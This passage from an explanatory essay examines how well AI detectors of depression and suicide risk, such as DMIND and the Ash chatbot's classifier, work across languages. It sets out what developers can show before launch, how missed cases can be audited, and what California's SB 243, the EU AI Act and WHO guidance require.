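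Where there is no AI detector, there is usually some other form of screening. Mor Prom offered a questionnaire before DMIND was available. DMIND's makers say that AI analysis is more accurate, but the hospital study did not test the questionnaire on the same people, so it can't show how many more depressed people DMIND finds. The study also did not follow participants to learn whether being flagged led to treatment. If the hotline's capacity limits how many people get help, a better detector changes only the order in which they get it. That may still save lives if the most severe cases come first, so it matters that DMIND rated 35 severe cases too low.

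A more cautious approach is to let the detector advise a person, who decides what to do. Both DMIND and Boamente follow this principle. Human review protects people from the worst effects of false alarms, since a psychologist on the phone can usually tell within minutes that someone is fine. It doesn't help people the detector misses, because nobody reviews their cases. In the opening example, even if reviewers cleared all 4,950 false alarms in the weaker language, the detector would still have missed 300 people. The reviewer also has to understand the language, because an English-speaking moderator who reads a machine translation of a Bengali post may dismiss a correct flag.

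The main argument for withholding detectors until someone has validated them locally is that there has been so little validation. Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 papers and found no rigorous validation in realistic clinical settings, and they knew of none of the systems being used in routine care. Only five of the papers raised fairness between groups. Caution is also warranted because DMIND's false-alarm rate changed between two sets of Thai speakers, and the rate could change more when a detector is brought in from another language.

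A blanket rule to wait for validation studies could leave speakers of smaller languages without any detector for years, because companies have little incentive to pay for the studies. But the DMIND study suggests that running them is manageable. Three hospitals and fewer than 400 participants were enough to reveal the false alarms and the severe cases that the app underrated. By then, the app had been open to the public for about two years.

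The evidence required should therefore depend on what happens when a detector flags someone. A company could reasonably show a helpline message on modest evidence, as long as the helpline answers in the user's language. The developer should test the detector on local patients before anyone uses its flags to decide whom clinicians call first. No detector described here is accurate enough to justify sending the police on the basis of a flag alone.

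### What to show before launch

A developer who wants to use a detector in a new language should be able to produce the following:

- Labels from native speakers, some of them clinicians, on text that people originally wrote in the language. In the review by Bleuze and colleagues, only 17 of the 201 papers specified that trained clinicians had provided the labels. A clinical interview is better still. For Wijayanti, Abror and colleagues (2026), in *MOODMIND*, an Indonesian pilot with tuberculosis patients, a doctor interviewed the patients without knowing about the app's test, so its result could not influence the diagnosis.
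- Recall and false-alarm rates for each language and major dialect, with margins of error. If recall is about 0.85, a margin of 5 points takes roughly 200 at-risk people. Three dialects would take 600, which is far more than most studies have but within reach of a national health service.
- A cut-off chosen for the language. The developer should set it on one group of local people and test it on another, because a cut-off always looks better on the people used to choose it. The choice should come with a plain statement of how many people it will miss and how many it will wrongly flag.
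- Enough staff to answer the flags in the user's language. A rough count is easy to make beforehand. globe.co.th, a Thai website, reports that 400 people tried DMIND for a month and health workers contacted 82 of them. At that rate, 100,000 users would need about 20,500 calls.
- Consent in the user's language that explains what a flag can lead to, including whether the company will ever contact the police. It should ask for no more data than the detector needs. Many DMIND users refused to turn on their cameras, and the developers found that the camera would have added nothing: F1 was 0.778 with text alone and 0.773 with text, voice and video.
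- A plan for finding the people the detector misses after launch.

The last of these is the hardest, because a company may never learn about a person the detector failed to flag. It does learn about false alarms, whenever a psychologist phones someone who is fine.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had an LLM search 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot, for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The users had agreed to share these conversations. Clinical psychologists then read conversations that the LLM had marked but Ash's own risk classifier had not. They found three cases of self-injury in which the user had received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk.

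Those are good results, but four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and no psychologist reads a conversation that both the LLM and the classifier overlook. Stamatis and colleagues therefore describe their failure rate as a lower bound. Together, the two models would probably miss more conversations in a language that both handle badly, so this kind of audit could make that language look as safe as one they handle well.

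Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would give an estimate of how many at-risk people the detector misses, but it takes a great deal of work. In the opening example, at equal false-alarm rates, the detector leaves about 94,000 people unflagged in each language, of whom 300 are at risk in the weaker language and 100 in the stronger. A clinician who checked 1,000 unflagged people in each language would expect to find about three at risk in the weaker and one in the stronger, too few to tell the languages apart. Checking 10,000 in each would be expected to find about 32 and 11, a clear difference.

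A cheaper approach is to read more of the cases that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are likely to be most common, and a smaller random sample of the rest. A hospital could also check how many patients who came in after a suicide attempt had used the detector beforehand, and what results they got. Patients would need to agree to this use of their records, but the check would find people whose distress both the model and human readers had missed in their writing.

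### What laws and guidance say about language

Besides its rule on measuring suicidal ideation, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. It does not require separate figures for each language, and even those would be a poor guide to missed cases. If a chatbot misses most suicidal Spanish speakers, it will make few referrals in Spanish, and a regulator could conclude that few Spanish-speaking users are in crisis.

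For high-risk systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients, the European Union's AI Act requires training and test data to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use. A regulator could reasonably interpret this as requiring Polish data for a detector used in Poland. But the Act sets no minimum recall in any language, and a detector that only shows users a helpline number might not count as high-risk.

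The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large AI models in health recommends that governments require independent audits after release, with published results broken down by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. Language would fit the same principle, but a company could report results for all three examples without breaking them down by language.

The AI industry has not agreed on a standard for English, let alone for other languages. Saltz and Leibowicz prepared their primer for a March 2026 workshop of more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and elsewhere. They list basic points the industry has not agreed on, including how to identify suicidal thoughts, when to involve human services and how to measure whether any of it works. The workshop focused on English and the United States, where most of the prominent companies are based, and left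 adaptation to other languages for later.

A short, useful rule could require companies to publish, for each language in which they offer a detector, the number of at-risk people in the test, the recall and false-alarm rate with their margins of error, and the hours when someone who speaks the language responds to flags. A company that had never tested its detector in Bengali would have to leave the Bengali entry blank, and hospitals and users could see that before relying on the detector.
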